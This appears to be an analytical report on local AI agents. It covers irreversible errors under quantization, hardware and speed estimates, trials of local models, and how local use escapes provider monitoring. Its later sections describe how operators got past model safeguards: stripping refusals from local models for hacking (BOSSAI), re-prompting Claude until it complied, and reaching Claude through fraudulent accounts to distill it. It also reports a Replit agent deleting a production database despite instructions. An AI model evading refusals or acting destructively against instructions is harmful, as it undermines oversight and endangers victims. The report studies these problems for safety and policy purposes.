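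### When one wrong action can't be undone

These measures still miss mistakes that produce no error message. Suppose a user with no backup asks a local agent to delete two old project folders. The agent makes ten calls to inspect folders and two to delete the old ones. If it misspells a name while inspecting, it gets an error and tries again, but if it gives the delete command the name of the wrong folder, the command permanently deletes that folder without reporting an error.

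Assume that each call has a 2% chance of being wrong at 16 bits and a 5% chance at 4 bits, and that the agent corrects every mistake it can. These numbers are invented, though the ratio matches the increase in Gemma's bad calls. The compounding formula for long tasks then gives:

| | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Success if the agent can retry every call | 100% | 100% |
| Success if it can't undo the two deletions | 96% | 90% |
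| Success if it can't retry any call | 78% | 54% |

A benchmark with a generous allowance would give the results in the first row. The second row applies on the user's computer, where the quantized agent deletes the wrong folder in about 10% of tasks instead of 4%.

We don't know whether quantization increases this kind of mistake. Gemma's extra errors were harmless in themselves, because a call to a missing tool does nothing. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the agent can make valid but wrong changes to orders. The final check should catch these, so it is mildly reassuring that retail scores didn't fall significantly at 4 bits.

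The few calls that change something seem to matter most. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied three large models on an earlier version of the benchmark. In the paper's examples, such calls made up 14% to 18% of all steps. Each extra or missing call of this kind, compared with a correct solution, cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%. Each extra or missing call that only read information cut the odds by at most 19%. The paper's system therefore asks the user to confirm only actions that would change something.

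A saved copy can make some actions reversible. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, permission to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. A backup of the folders would meet these conditions, but a copy of an email wouldn't, because the recipient may have read it. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 agent tools in their least reversible class, although these are draft labels produced with AI assistance.

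Irreversible mistakes also need to be counted separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The paper keeps such violations out of its overall reliability score because an average can make an agent look safe even if it causes a catastrophe 1% of the time.

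## How much hardware does an autonomous agent need?

A 24 GB graphics card, or a laptop with 48 to 64 GB of memory, can run the best small agents at a comfortable speed. These agents finish many small, clearly specified coding tasks. There is no good evidence yet that an agent on any consumer machine can reliably complete long tasks without supervision. The agent's error rate seems to be a bigger obstacle than memory or speed.

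### Does the model fit?

The weights take up most of the memory:

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8.

A 27B model needs 54 GB at 16 bits per weight and 27 GB at 8 bits, so neither version fits on a 24 GB card. At 4.5 bits, a typical average for a "4-bit" file, the formula gives 15.2 GB. Real files are somewhat larger. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* puts the 4-bit weights of Qwen3.8-27B at about 17 GB. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) gives about 18 GB for the version that runs in Foundry Local, Microsoft's software for running models locally.

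The KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text already read, also needs room. For each token, an attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in each of its key-value heads:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number.

According to Qwen's model card, only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers use this kind of attention. The other 48 keep a summary of fixed size, however long the text gets. Each of the 16 has 4 key-value heads of size 256. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the keys and values for one token take up 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes. A context of 64K (65,536) tokens then needs 4.3 GB, and the full context of 262,144 tokens needs 17.2 GB. If all 64 layers kept a growing cache, even 64K tokens would take 17.2 GB and wouldn't fit beside the weights.

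These results agree with what Microsoft reports. Meswani writes that a 24 GB card can handle contexts of up to 64K tokens and that cards with 32 GB or more can handle the full 262K. The full context fits in 32 GB only if the software also quantizes the cache, which Foundry Local does. At 8 bits per number, the cache shrinks to 8.6 GB, which brings the total to about 27 GB.

Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) provides a second check of the formula. The laptop had 64 GB of memory, of which the GPU could use 31.9 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). The model and a small helper model took up 23.4 GiB, which left about 8.6 GiB for the cache of a full-length context. The formula gives 16 GiB for that cache at 16 bits and 8 GiB at 8 bits, so it must have been stored at close to 8 bits.

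A mixture-of-experts model needs less cache but more room for its weights. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the formula gives 19.7 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. Raschka's *Using Local Coding Agents* lists the download at 22 GB, and NVIDIA's *Your chosen agent connected to a local model in one command* lists a similar file at 23 GB. Either file nearly fills a 24 GB card, leaving little room for the cache. Users can choose a slightly smaller file or keep some of the weights in system memory, which is slower.

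### How fast can it write?

To write a token, the software has to read all the active weights and the cache from memory. This sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

The table applies all three formulas to an RTX 3090, an older 24 GB gaming card that can read about 936 GB per second. The 27B model is dense, meaning it uses every weight for every token. For the 35B model, we assume 10 layers with a growing cache, each with 2 key-value heads of size 256.

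| | 27B dense | 35B, 3B active |
|---|---|---|
| Actual size of 4-bit weights | 17–18 GB | 22–23 GB |
| Cache for 64K tokens, 16 bits | 4.3 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Total | 21–22 GB | 23–24 GB |
| Weights read per token | 17 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Speed limit with little context | 55 tokens/s | 550 tokens/s |
| Speed limit with 64K tokens | 44 tokens/s | 310 tokens/s |

Real speeds are well below these limits. ai-suka's *DFlash on RTX 3090* (2026) reports that a 27B model with 16 GB of weights generates at most 37.7 tokens per second on this card, or 64% of the theoretical limit of 58. Hessling's *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis* reports a measured speed of 52.1 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 with about 20 GB of its memory in use. Tom's Hardware gives that card's bandwidth as 1.8 TB per second, which would put the limit at about 90 tokens per second and the measured speed at 58% of it.

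Mixture-of-experts models are much faster than dense ones, but they fall further short of the speed expected from the number of weights they read. In *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti*, njannasch got about 98 tokens per second from a 35B model with 3B active parameters and 31 from the dense 27B on the same 16 GB card. The 35B model reads about a ninth as many weights per token but was only about three times as fast. Fixed overhead for each token, which takes up a larger share of the time when there are fewer weights to read, could explain part of the difference. Neither model fits in 16 GB at ordinary 4-bit precision, so both must have been compressed further or kept partly in slower memory.

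#### Writing several tokens per read

Speculative decoding gets around the limit by having a small draft model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass, so a single read of the weights can produce several tokens. On Microsoft's laptop, each pass produced 3.58 tokens on average and the agent received 27.3 tokens per second. That is 7.6 passes per second, so without the draft model the large model would have written only about 8 tokens per second.

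The gain depends on how predictable the text is and on the software. ai-suka reports 129.5 tokens per second on HumanEval's short coding problems, 3.4 times the ordinary speed. But in *Three months of speed up experiments on a 3090 Ti*, a 27B model serving an agent started at 43 tokens per second and ended at 39 to 49, and the main benefit was that its speed no longer collapsed in long contexts. njannasch found that one form of the technique made the 35B model 1.47 times as fast but the dense model 42% slower.

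### How long does a 50-step task take?

An agent spends time reading as well as writing:

time = new input tokens / reading speed + output tokens / writing speed + time spent running tools.

The software only has to process new input, as long as it keeps its cached results for the text it has already read. It can process many input tokens at once, so reading is much faster than writing. In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, Couch (2026) measured about 690 tokens per second for reading and 53 for writing with Gemma 4 26B on a MacBook. A 5,000-token prompt took 7 seconds to process the first time and about 0.02 seconds once it was in the cache.

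Microsoft's laptop test gives a realistic workload. In the first 33 minutes, the agent made 45 requests totaling 2.3 million input tokens (92% from the cache) and generated 38,000 output tokens. The average request had about 51,000 input tokens, about 4,100 of them uncached, and produced about 840 output tokens. At the same pace, 50 steps would take 37 minutes.

The next table gives estimates for the same 50 steps on a 24 GB card, assuming each model processes 1,000 input tokens per second. The dense model is assumed to generate 40 output tokens per second, and the mixture-of-experts model 100.

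| | 27B dense | 35B, 3B active |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 42,000 tokens | 18 min | 7 min |
| Reading 204,000 new tokens | 3 min | 3 min |
| Total, before running tools | 21 min | 10 min |
| Total if nothing is cached | 60 min | 50 min |

Without the cache, the software would have to read about 2.6 million tokens and would spend most of its time rereading old text. In a similar example from Raschka, a local model running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, read 578,000 tokens over 25 turns and wrote only 4,500.

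The estimate is probably optimistic for a 24 GB card. If the average request has 51,000 tokens, some later requests probably exceed the 64K limit, and the harness has to replace old text with a summary. The software must then process the summary and everything after it from scratch.

Long reasoning could add far more time. If the dense model wrote 5,000 tokens at each step instead of 840, writing alone would take 1.7 hours. Qwen warns that less reasoning can lead to more failures and retries, so it isn't always faster. Speed alone still doesn't rule out a 50-step task on home hardware, because a user could leave it running over lunch or, at worst, overnight.

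### What local agents have finished

Several programmers have published trials of current models on their own machines. They used few tasks and mostly judged the results themselves, so the success rates are rough, but the trials show what these models do outside the standard benchmarks.

Models running on a laptop can often make small code edits with a clear goal. Couch asked agents to find some lines of code, move them into a new function and call that function from the old location, then tested the result. On a 48 GB MacBook with an M4 Pro chip, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B each succeeded in 9 of 10 runs. Four months earlier, three older models of 14B to 24B had scored zero. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval around 90% is about 60% to 98%, and all the runs used the same task. The test is also a poor way to rank strong models, since GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning passed only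 half its runs.

In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) ran an agent with Gemma 4 26B on a 64 GB Mac from 2022. The agent split a Python script into five or six modules, corrected type hints, wrote unit tests and set up a basic project for a recommendation system. Boykis puts its accuracy and speed at about 75% of a frontier model's, but calls such judgments a personal "vibe metric". Boykis says local models could not do these tasks six months earlier.

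#### The same model, different results

Results can vary a lot between setups. Böckeler (2026), in *Experiences with local models for coding*, tested agents on two Macs, an M3 Max with 48 GB of memory and an M5 Pro with 64 GB. The first task was to sort a bar chart and relabel its axis with cumulative percentages. When Böckeler worked with the models interactively, Gemma 4 26B did best, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 15 minutes of back and forth. In automated runs, Gemma failed all three attempts and Qwen succeeded in both of its attempts.

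The second task was to add a chart of visitors' countries to a single file. Qwen failed five of seven automated runs, each time because the country labels were missing. On the 64 GB Mac, with the same settings, it failed only once. Böckeler has no explanation for the difference. If there were also seven runs on that machine, a gap as large as 6 successes to 2 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the extra memory may not have caused the difference.

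Raschka's tests suggest that the harness matters too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chose the right tool and arguments in only three of five test requests when it had to answer in one response. With a harness that could run the tools, it solved four of five small coding tasks in Qwen-Code, the Qwen team's own harness, and all five in both Codex and Claude Code. Five tasks are too few to rank the harnesses, but the model did not depend on Qwen-Code. It ran at about 40 tokens per second on a Mac Mini and 30 on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop computer, and used up to 30 GB of memory with a 50,000-token context.

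Memory did cause some failures. An 80B Qwen model completed Böckeler's first task on the 64 GB Mac, but the software crashed when Böckeler sent another message. Even the 35B model barely fit in 48 GB, and Böckeler had to close other large programs to run it. Boykis writes that the KV cache grew to 64 GB. That was all the memory the Mac had, so the figure probably includes the weights and other programs.

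#### Where the agents needed help

Böckeler tried to build a game by having Claude Sonnet write the plan and Qwen write the code. Qwen started well but failed when the logic became more complex, so a good plan wasn't enough. Böckeler now uses the local model for small, simple tasks, which a larger model has often planned first. A colleague, Jigar Jani, writes almost all his code with the same model on a 48 GB MacBook, but stresses that he has to review the code carefully.

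Couch reports that Gemma 4 still has to be interrupted and steered. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes a small software company that bought an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card well above the consumer range. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still doesn't trust Qwen to work unsupervised. Its worst problems were looping endlessly and making up information, and Ellis saw both most often when the model was quantized to fit a consumer card.

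An agent can run fast and score well on benchmarks but still fail to finish the job. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini writes about 200 tokens per second on two RTX 3090 cards and beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. But in the first independent test of real coding work, it ranked below Qwen because it read the code and never edited a file.

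### A 145B model on a laptop?

A new design could change how large a model fits on a given machine. In November 2026, Edge0 (2026) released Edge0-145B, an open-weight model with 145 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active for each token. The company reports that the model runs on a laptop with peak memory use of 29 GB, processing more than 1,100 input tokens per second and generating more than 80 output tokens per second.

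At 4 bits, 145 billion parameters would normally take up more than 72 GB. Edge0 reduces the size by having each group of 64 experts share two large matrices, so each expert stores only the small part unique to it. It also spreads the model over three kinds of storage. The experts used most often stay in GPU memory, a library of about 40 GB sits in system memory, and about 48 GB of vocabulary data stays on the solid-state drive until it is used.

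The 29 GB can't cover the whole model, because the expert library alone is larger than that, so the model may not run well on a 32 GB laptop. The speed is more plausible. Ten billion active parameters at 4 bits come to 5 GB per token, so 80 tokens per second would require reading 400 GB per second, or less with the speculative decoding that Edge0 uses.

All these figures come from Edge0, which also claims that the model's coding and agent abilities rival those of frontier cloud models. If outside tests confirm both the memory use and the abilities, laptops could run far stronger agents than the 27B to 35B models in the other trials.

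### The compute floor by type of task

The compute floor is the least hardware on which an agent can finish a type of task at a stated success rate. The floor depends on that rate. Han and colleagues' 4B model fixed 39% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and its weights need only about 8 GB of memory at 16 bits. A success rate of 70% or more requires a much larger model.

| Type of task | Smallest hardware with some evidence | Success rate | Evidence |
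|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | About 2 GB for a 3B model at 4 bits | At least 80% | AgentFloor |
| Chain of two calls | About 5 GB for an 8B model at 4 bits | 84% | AgentFloor |
| Small, clearly specified code change | 48 GB laptop with a 26B or 35B model | 90% on one task | Couch |
| Bug repair in a real project | Probably a 32 GB card with a 27B model | 62% on SWE-bench Pro | Qwen, on unstated hardware |
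| Long unsupervised work | None shown | At most 16% | AgentFloor |

The memory figures in the first two rows are calculated from the models' sizes and exclude the cache. A computer with 8 GB should be enough for either. AgentFloor's 2B model did nearly as well on two-call chains, but that result is too uncertain to justify a lower minimum.

Small code changes could well need less than 48 GB. A 4-bit copy of Gemma 4 26B takes 16 to 19 GB, so it should fit on a 24 GB card, and the smaller machine wouldn't by itself make the model's answers worse. But the 90% applies to a single task. The same class of model succeeded in only two of seven runs on one of Böckeler's tasks, which looked about as easy.

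The row on bug repair is an extrapolation. Qwen tested its model with a context of 256K tokens, which needs a card with about 32 GB even with quantized weights and cache. Qwen probably also measured the score with unquantized weights. A model of this size usually loses little accuracy with four-bit weights, but someone would have to run the benchmark on such a card to confirm the 62%.

#### Why more hardware may not be enough for long tasks

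Home computers can already run an agent for hours. On Microsoft's laptop, an agent reviewed code from two open-source projects for three hours at a steady speed, while the GPU averaged 41 watts and peaked at 67 °C. These measurements show that the laptop can sustain the work, but they don't show whether the agent's reviews were correct.

Reliability is a harder requirement to meet than hardware. If errors are independent and the agent can't recover from them, it must get 99.6% of its steps right to finish 80% of 50-step tasks. More memory helps if the agent fails because it runs out of context, or if the extra space allows a better model. A faster card doesn't make the same agent more accurate, but it leaves time for more attempts, which helps if there is a reliable way to check the results.

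The table's 16% for long work comes from AgentFloor tasks with only 8 to 12 tool calls. Newer models may do better. Qwen reports 70.7% for Qwen3.8-27B on CoWorkBench, a test of long office tasks, but Qwen built that test itself. On Agents' Last Exam, another demanding test, the same model fully passed only 20.4% of the tasks at the first attempt. METR hasn't published a time horizon for any model of this kind. At most, this evidence supports expecting some long tasks to succeed on a 24 or 32 GB card, but nobody has measured the success rate well.

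### How far behind the frontier is a home computer?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card, such as an RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It measured this lag as the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a small open-weight model matching it. It used four measures: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning; the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests; and LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

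Epoch AI's published data makes it possible to recalculate the lag at the end of its series, in August 2025:

| Measure | Best small model | First frontier model to match its score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74% | o1, December 2024 | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 82% | o1, December 2024 | 7 months |
| Intelligence Index | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, 53 | o3-mini, January 2025 | 6 months |
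| LMArena | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, 1,382 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |

The four results are close together, which makes the estimate more convincing for general question answering, but they are more than a year old. On Epoch AI's newer capability index, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but the index includes open models far too large for a home computer.

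*How far behind are open models* partly tests Epoch AI's caveat that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks. It compared open models of any size with closed ones and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Tuning would produce this pattern, though the private benchmarks may also measure different abilities. If small models show a similar difference, Epoch AI's estimate could be several months too short.

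#### Does the lag hold for agents?

Qwen3.8-27B provides a useful check because it came out in August 2026, six months after Claude Opus 4.6, and Qwen's model card compares the two. The Qwen model was ahead on SWE-bench Pro and behind on command-line work and generating whole repositories. The card also includes these tests:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Built by Qwen? |
|---|---|---|---|
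| Using a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 84.3 | 72.7 | No |
| Using a phone (AndroidWorld) | 81.9 | 62.0 | No |
| Software tasks with images (SWE-MM) | 38.6 | 27.1 | No |
| Software engineering (QwenSWEBench) | 79.0 | 63.8 | Yes |
| Long office tasks (CoWorkBench) | 70.7 | 68.2 | Yes |

On these scores, a model small enough for a home computer matched or beat a six-month-old frontier model on most agent tasks. A commenter on Qwen's discussion page wrongly objected that it won only on Alibaba's own benchmarks; Qwen built neither OSWorld nor AndroidWorld. The commenter also pointed out that Qwen left out Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, all newer than the model it chose. This makes the card a poor guide to the current frontier, but it doesn't affect a comparison with the frontier of six months earlier.

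The 8-point lead on SWE-bench Pro could partly reflect differences in testing. Qwen ran its own models in Claude Code on a version of the benchmark with faulty tasks corrected, while the Opus score is the officially reported one.

The lag was slightly longer for an earlier pair of models. Qwen3.6-27B came out in April 2026, five months after Claude Opus 4.5, and nearly matched it in Qwen's own measurements. The two tied at 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. Opus led on SWE-bench Verified (80.9% to 77.2%), Pro (57.1% to 53.5%) and Multilingual (77.5% to 71.3%).

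A home user won't necessarily get the same results. Qwen's coding tests used a 256K-token context, four times what fits on a 24 GB GPU in Foundry Local. The model also reasons at its highest setting by default, and its model card recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning. At the 27 tokens per second that Microsoft measured, a reply that used them all would take 2.7 hours. The model card doesn't include running times or token counts, so readers can't tell how much reasoning the scores required.

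After running a quantized Gemma 4 on a laptop, Couch judged in April 2026 that it was about as usable as Claude Code had been with Claude Sonnet 4, released 11 months earlier, though not quite as good. An 11-month lag is near the top of Epoch AI's range, and Qwen's scores put the lag near the bottom. A lag of 6 to 12 months is therefore a reasonable estimate for short and medium-length agent tasks. However, Böckeler tried to use a local model for everyday work and found its coding abilities "very far away" from those of larger models.

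## What can a provider no longer see when agents run locally?

When an agent runs entirely on its user's machine, the company that made the model can't see the requests, ban the user or withdraw the model. Home computers can already handle many short tasks, so users can do that work without a provider seeing it. People have used local models to break into organizations and to run a national surveillance system. Providers found out about most of the known operations because the operators also used hosted models.

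### How API monitoring works

API monitoring is a provider's inspection of the requests sent to its hosted models and the accounts that send them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts, and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. The first hint may come from automated tools, enforcement staff, partner organizations or public information.

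A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how these steps fit together. In May 2026, a classifier (a program that sorts requests by risk) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The classifier had stopped every exchange, but investigators kept looking because the application named a military research institute as the place of work. They traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days and later routed the platform's biology prompts to more permissive models.

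A classifier can also miss misuse if each request looks innocent. A China-based company used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. In two weeks, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. The company's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and the fraud wasn't visible in any single exchange. To catch a scheme like this, a provider has to look at patterns across accounts or get a tip from someone else. Anthropic found a propaganda operation in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from Meta.

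Both companies have published many such cases. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten, including scams, influence campaigns and cyber threats. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts that probably originated in China. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports another set of bans from August.

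Monitoring sometimes catches misuse before it has much effect. Anthropic removed an account behind about 70 fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles but attracted little genuine attention. Anthropic also reports failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions without intervention. The companies choose which cases to publish and can't count the misuse they never notice, so their reports don't show what share of misuse they catch.

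### What is lost without the server

When an agent runs locally, its work doesn't pass through the provider's servers, so the provider has no log of the prompts, the replies or the account behind them. Many people run agents locally for this privacy, but it also removes a source of evidence for the authorities. Anthropic publishes half-yearly reports on government requests for data, but a model's developer can't hand over records that exist only on the user's laptop.

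Logs also let a provider search past activity for patterns. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. Nobody can run the same search on the activity of downloaded copies of a model.

Banning a user also doesn't shut down a system that already runs on local models. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The platform can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant check removed from the dossier component. The finished system runs on the agency's premises with local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further engineering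 but had no effect on the system.

Third, the provider can no longer recall a faulty model. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, one user it later banned had to move to Haiku 4.5. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old file still works, and so do any quantized copies other people have made. This matters for accidents as well as misuse. If a 4-bit agent starts deleting the wrong folders, its developer may never hear about it, let alone be able to stop it.

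Finally, incidents become harder to count. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack on schools in the UK in which a language model probably wrote some of the commands. After a failed command, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. But investigators had no access to the attacker's machine, so they couldn't tell which model the attacker used, whether it ran locally, or whether a person was copying its output by hand. Anyone counting attacks that used local models would have to leave this one out or guess whether it belongs.

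### Which tasks can leave the provider's view?

The evidence on small agents' abilities suggests a rough division:

| Type of task | Evidence on ability | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting text, one or two tool calls, small code edits | Good local models often succeed | Nothing, if the user stays local |
| Work split between a hosted and a local model | Works best if the local part is simple | Only the hosted part |
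| Long work without supervision | Small models failed most of AgentFloor's longest tasks | The requests, but not what the user does with the results |

Some of the misuse that providers have caught belongs in the first row. The operator in Kenya used Claude to polish batches of 50 posts on topics chosen beforehand. An operator in Bangladesh generated fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three stories. Both mainly needed a large volume of text, and rewriting and content generation are among the tasks that 4-bit weights degrade least. A local model could probably do this work in English, but its quality in Bengali is less certain because the studies of small agents hardly cover it.

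What a provider can see depends on how the work is split between hosted and local models. If a hosted model writes the plan and a local one writes the code, as in Böckeler's game, the provider can see only the plan. In Mali, a hosted model helped to build the software and local models now run it, so the provider may no longer see the work once it starts to affect people.

Splitting work between several hosted models also leaves each provider with an incomplete picture. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that more and more of the operations OpenAI disrupted appeared to use several models. Those providers can still share information with each other. The dating company used other companies' models for images and suggested replies, and Anthropic was able to alert those companies, but there would have been no provider to alert if the models had run locally.

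Hosted models still have a clear advantage in the third row. One group in China used Claude to search around the clock for unknown security flaws, and one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. No published test shows a model on a home computer doing anything similar.

Instead of using an API, government agencies and companies can also run open-weight models that are far too large for a laptop. These models trail the frontier by less than the ones that fit on a home computer, so well-funded users can move difficult work out of a provider's view sooner than hobbyists can.

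### Is monitoring losing its value?

Some people argue that monitoring covers less harmful use as local agents improve. The best argument for this is that many kinds of harm require a certain level of ability, not the best model available. If a model from early 2026 could help build a surveillance platform, a local model that matches it can too, however much frontier models have improved since.

Anthropic's cases support this argument. Apart from one distillation case, the misuse it reported in September involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its stronger Fable and Mythos models. By Qwen's figures, Qwen3.8-27B already rivals Claude Opus 4.6 on many agent tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes the cyber cases as cheaper versions of existing attacks. Such routine work is also the easiest to hand to a weaker model.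 People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch to local models first, so providers could be left seeing mainly the careless users.

The opposing view is that the most dangerous work needs the strongest models, so monitoring still covers what matters most. The lengths people go to for access are good evidence for this, since they wouldn't have much reason to bother if a free downloadable model were good enough. One criminal operation attacked about thirty AI companies in four days trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed. The operator of the biology platform rebuilt its access within days of being banned.

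Monitoring can also reduce the help someone gets without ending their access. A researcher working on a dangerous form of bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers on the stronger models blocked the topic, so all the work took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and benefited much less than they would have from a stronger model.

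This example also shows the weakness of the second position. Couch found Gemma 4 on a laptop about as usable as Sonnet 4 for coding. Small models know fewer facts, so this doesn't mean Gemma could have helped as much with virology. But if local models do become as helpful with virology, pushing people towards a weaker hosted model will no longer keep them under observation.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability. For propaganda, fraud and surveillance it mostly does, because last year's model is just as useful for them this year. Breaking into computers is different, since defenders can use newer models to fix the flaws that an older one would find. Biology probably has a fixed level too, though perhaps a high one. Where the level is fixed, monitoring helps mainly in the period after a hosted model reaches it and before a local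 one does. That period is still valuable, but the estimate of 6 to 12 months for home computers comes from general and agent tests, and it could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill.

### What the known cases show

Controlled experiments can't settle this question. For example, the study in which local agents reproduced known software vulnerabilities measured what the agents can do in a test environment, with no victims. The cases below come from investigations of real people, but as far as anyone knows, two of the cases never got past development.

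| Case | What the local model did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI, a hacking campaign | Took over work that hosted models refused | Confirmed breaches |
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Runs inside the finished system | In use |
| Chinese influence campaigns | Monitoring and writing, according to one user | Campaigns ran, but the local models' role is unconfirmed |
| Russian drone swarm | Was meant to choose between attacking, observing and returning | Simulation and tests on real circuit boards |
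| Chinese electronic-warfare software | Connected to the software as a tool | In development |

Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes the most informative case, a single operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Commercial hosted models helped build the system but refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their replies included lectures about the law. The operator then switched to local models altered to remove their refusals.

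The altered models were less effective and short of computing power. The agents made frequent mistakes, produced more output than one person could easily handle, and skipped potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they classified them as outside their instructions. The campaign still broke into universities and emergency services and stole medical data. The local models presumably did much of the offensive work, since the hosted ones had refused it. The agents' failures fit the view that serious work needs a stronger model, but an unreliable agent can still do harm if it has hundreds of targets and needs to succeed against only a few.

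A refusal may achieve little, as the case from OpenAI's February 2026 report shows. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports from this user described locally deployed models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had used them. The campaign seems to have had little effect, and most of its posts got no response.

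OpenAI learned about this campaign only because the user came back for help with editing. Anthropic discovered the Malian system, the drone project and the electronic-warfare software through the parts of the work that its own model did. The published record is therefore biased. An operation that never uses a hosted model won't appear in any provider's report unless a victim or a security company uncovers it. This bias also weakens the argument from how hard people try to get access, because providers don't see the people who were satisfied with a local model.

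The cases also provide little evidence about home computers. An intelligence service can afford servers, and the full version of DeepSeek-R1 is far too large for a laptop. Only BOSSAI clearly involves one person working with limited hardware.

The evidence favours the first position for work of moderate difficulty. People have already used local models to help with intrusions and surveillance, and providers could do little about it. The second position is still plausible for the hardest work, since nobody has documented a local agent carrying out a long and technically demanding operation by itself. But that is weak evidence, because the main observers can't see local use.

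### Copying through the API

By monitoring its API, a provider can also catch other developers copying its model. Distilling a closed model requires its outputs, and collecting millions of them leaves traces in account records and request patterns.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models, but says these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

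Its September report made larger accusations. The daily averages below are calculated from the totals, assuming the first two campaigns lasted the full three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
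| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also named MiniMax again, along with SenseTime, which it says bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. It attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence, but outsiders can't check the account data behind that judgment. The rise since February could reflect better detection as well as more copying.

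These accusations matter for local agents because Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and small Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models are among the best that fit on a home computer. Anthropic doesn't say how much the small versions gained. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B in April, before the period in which Anthropic counted the 151 million exchanges, so those exchanges can't explain that model's scores.

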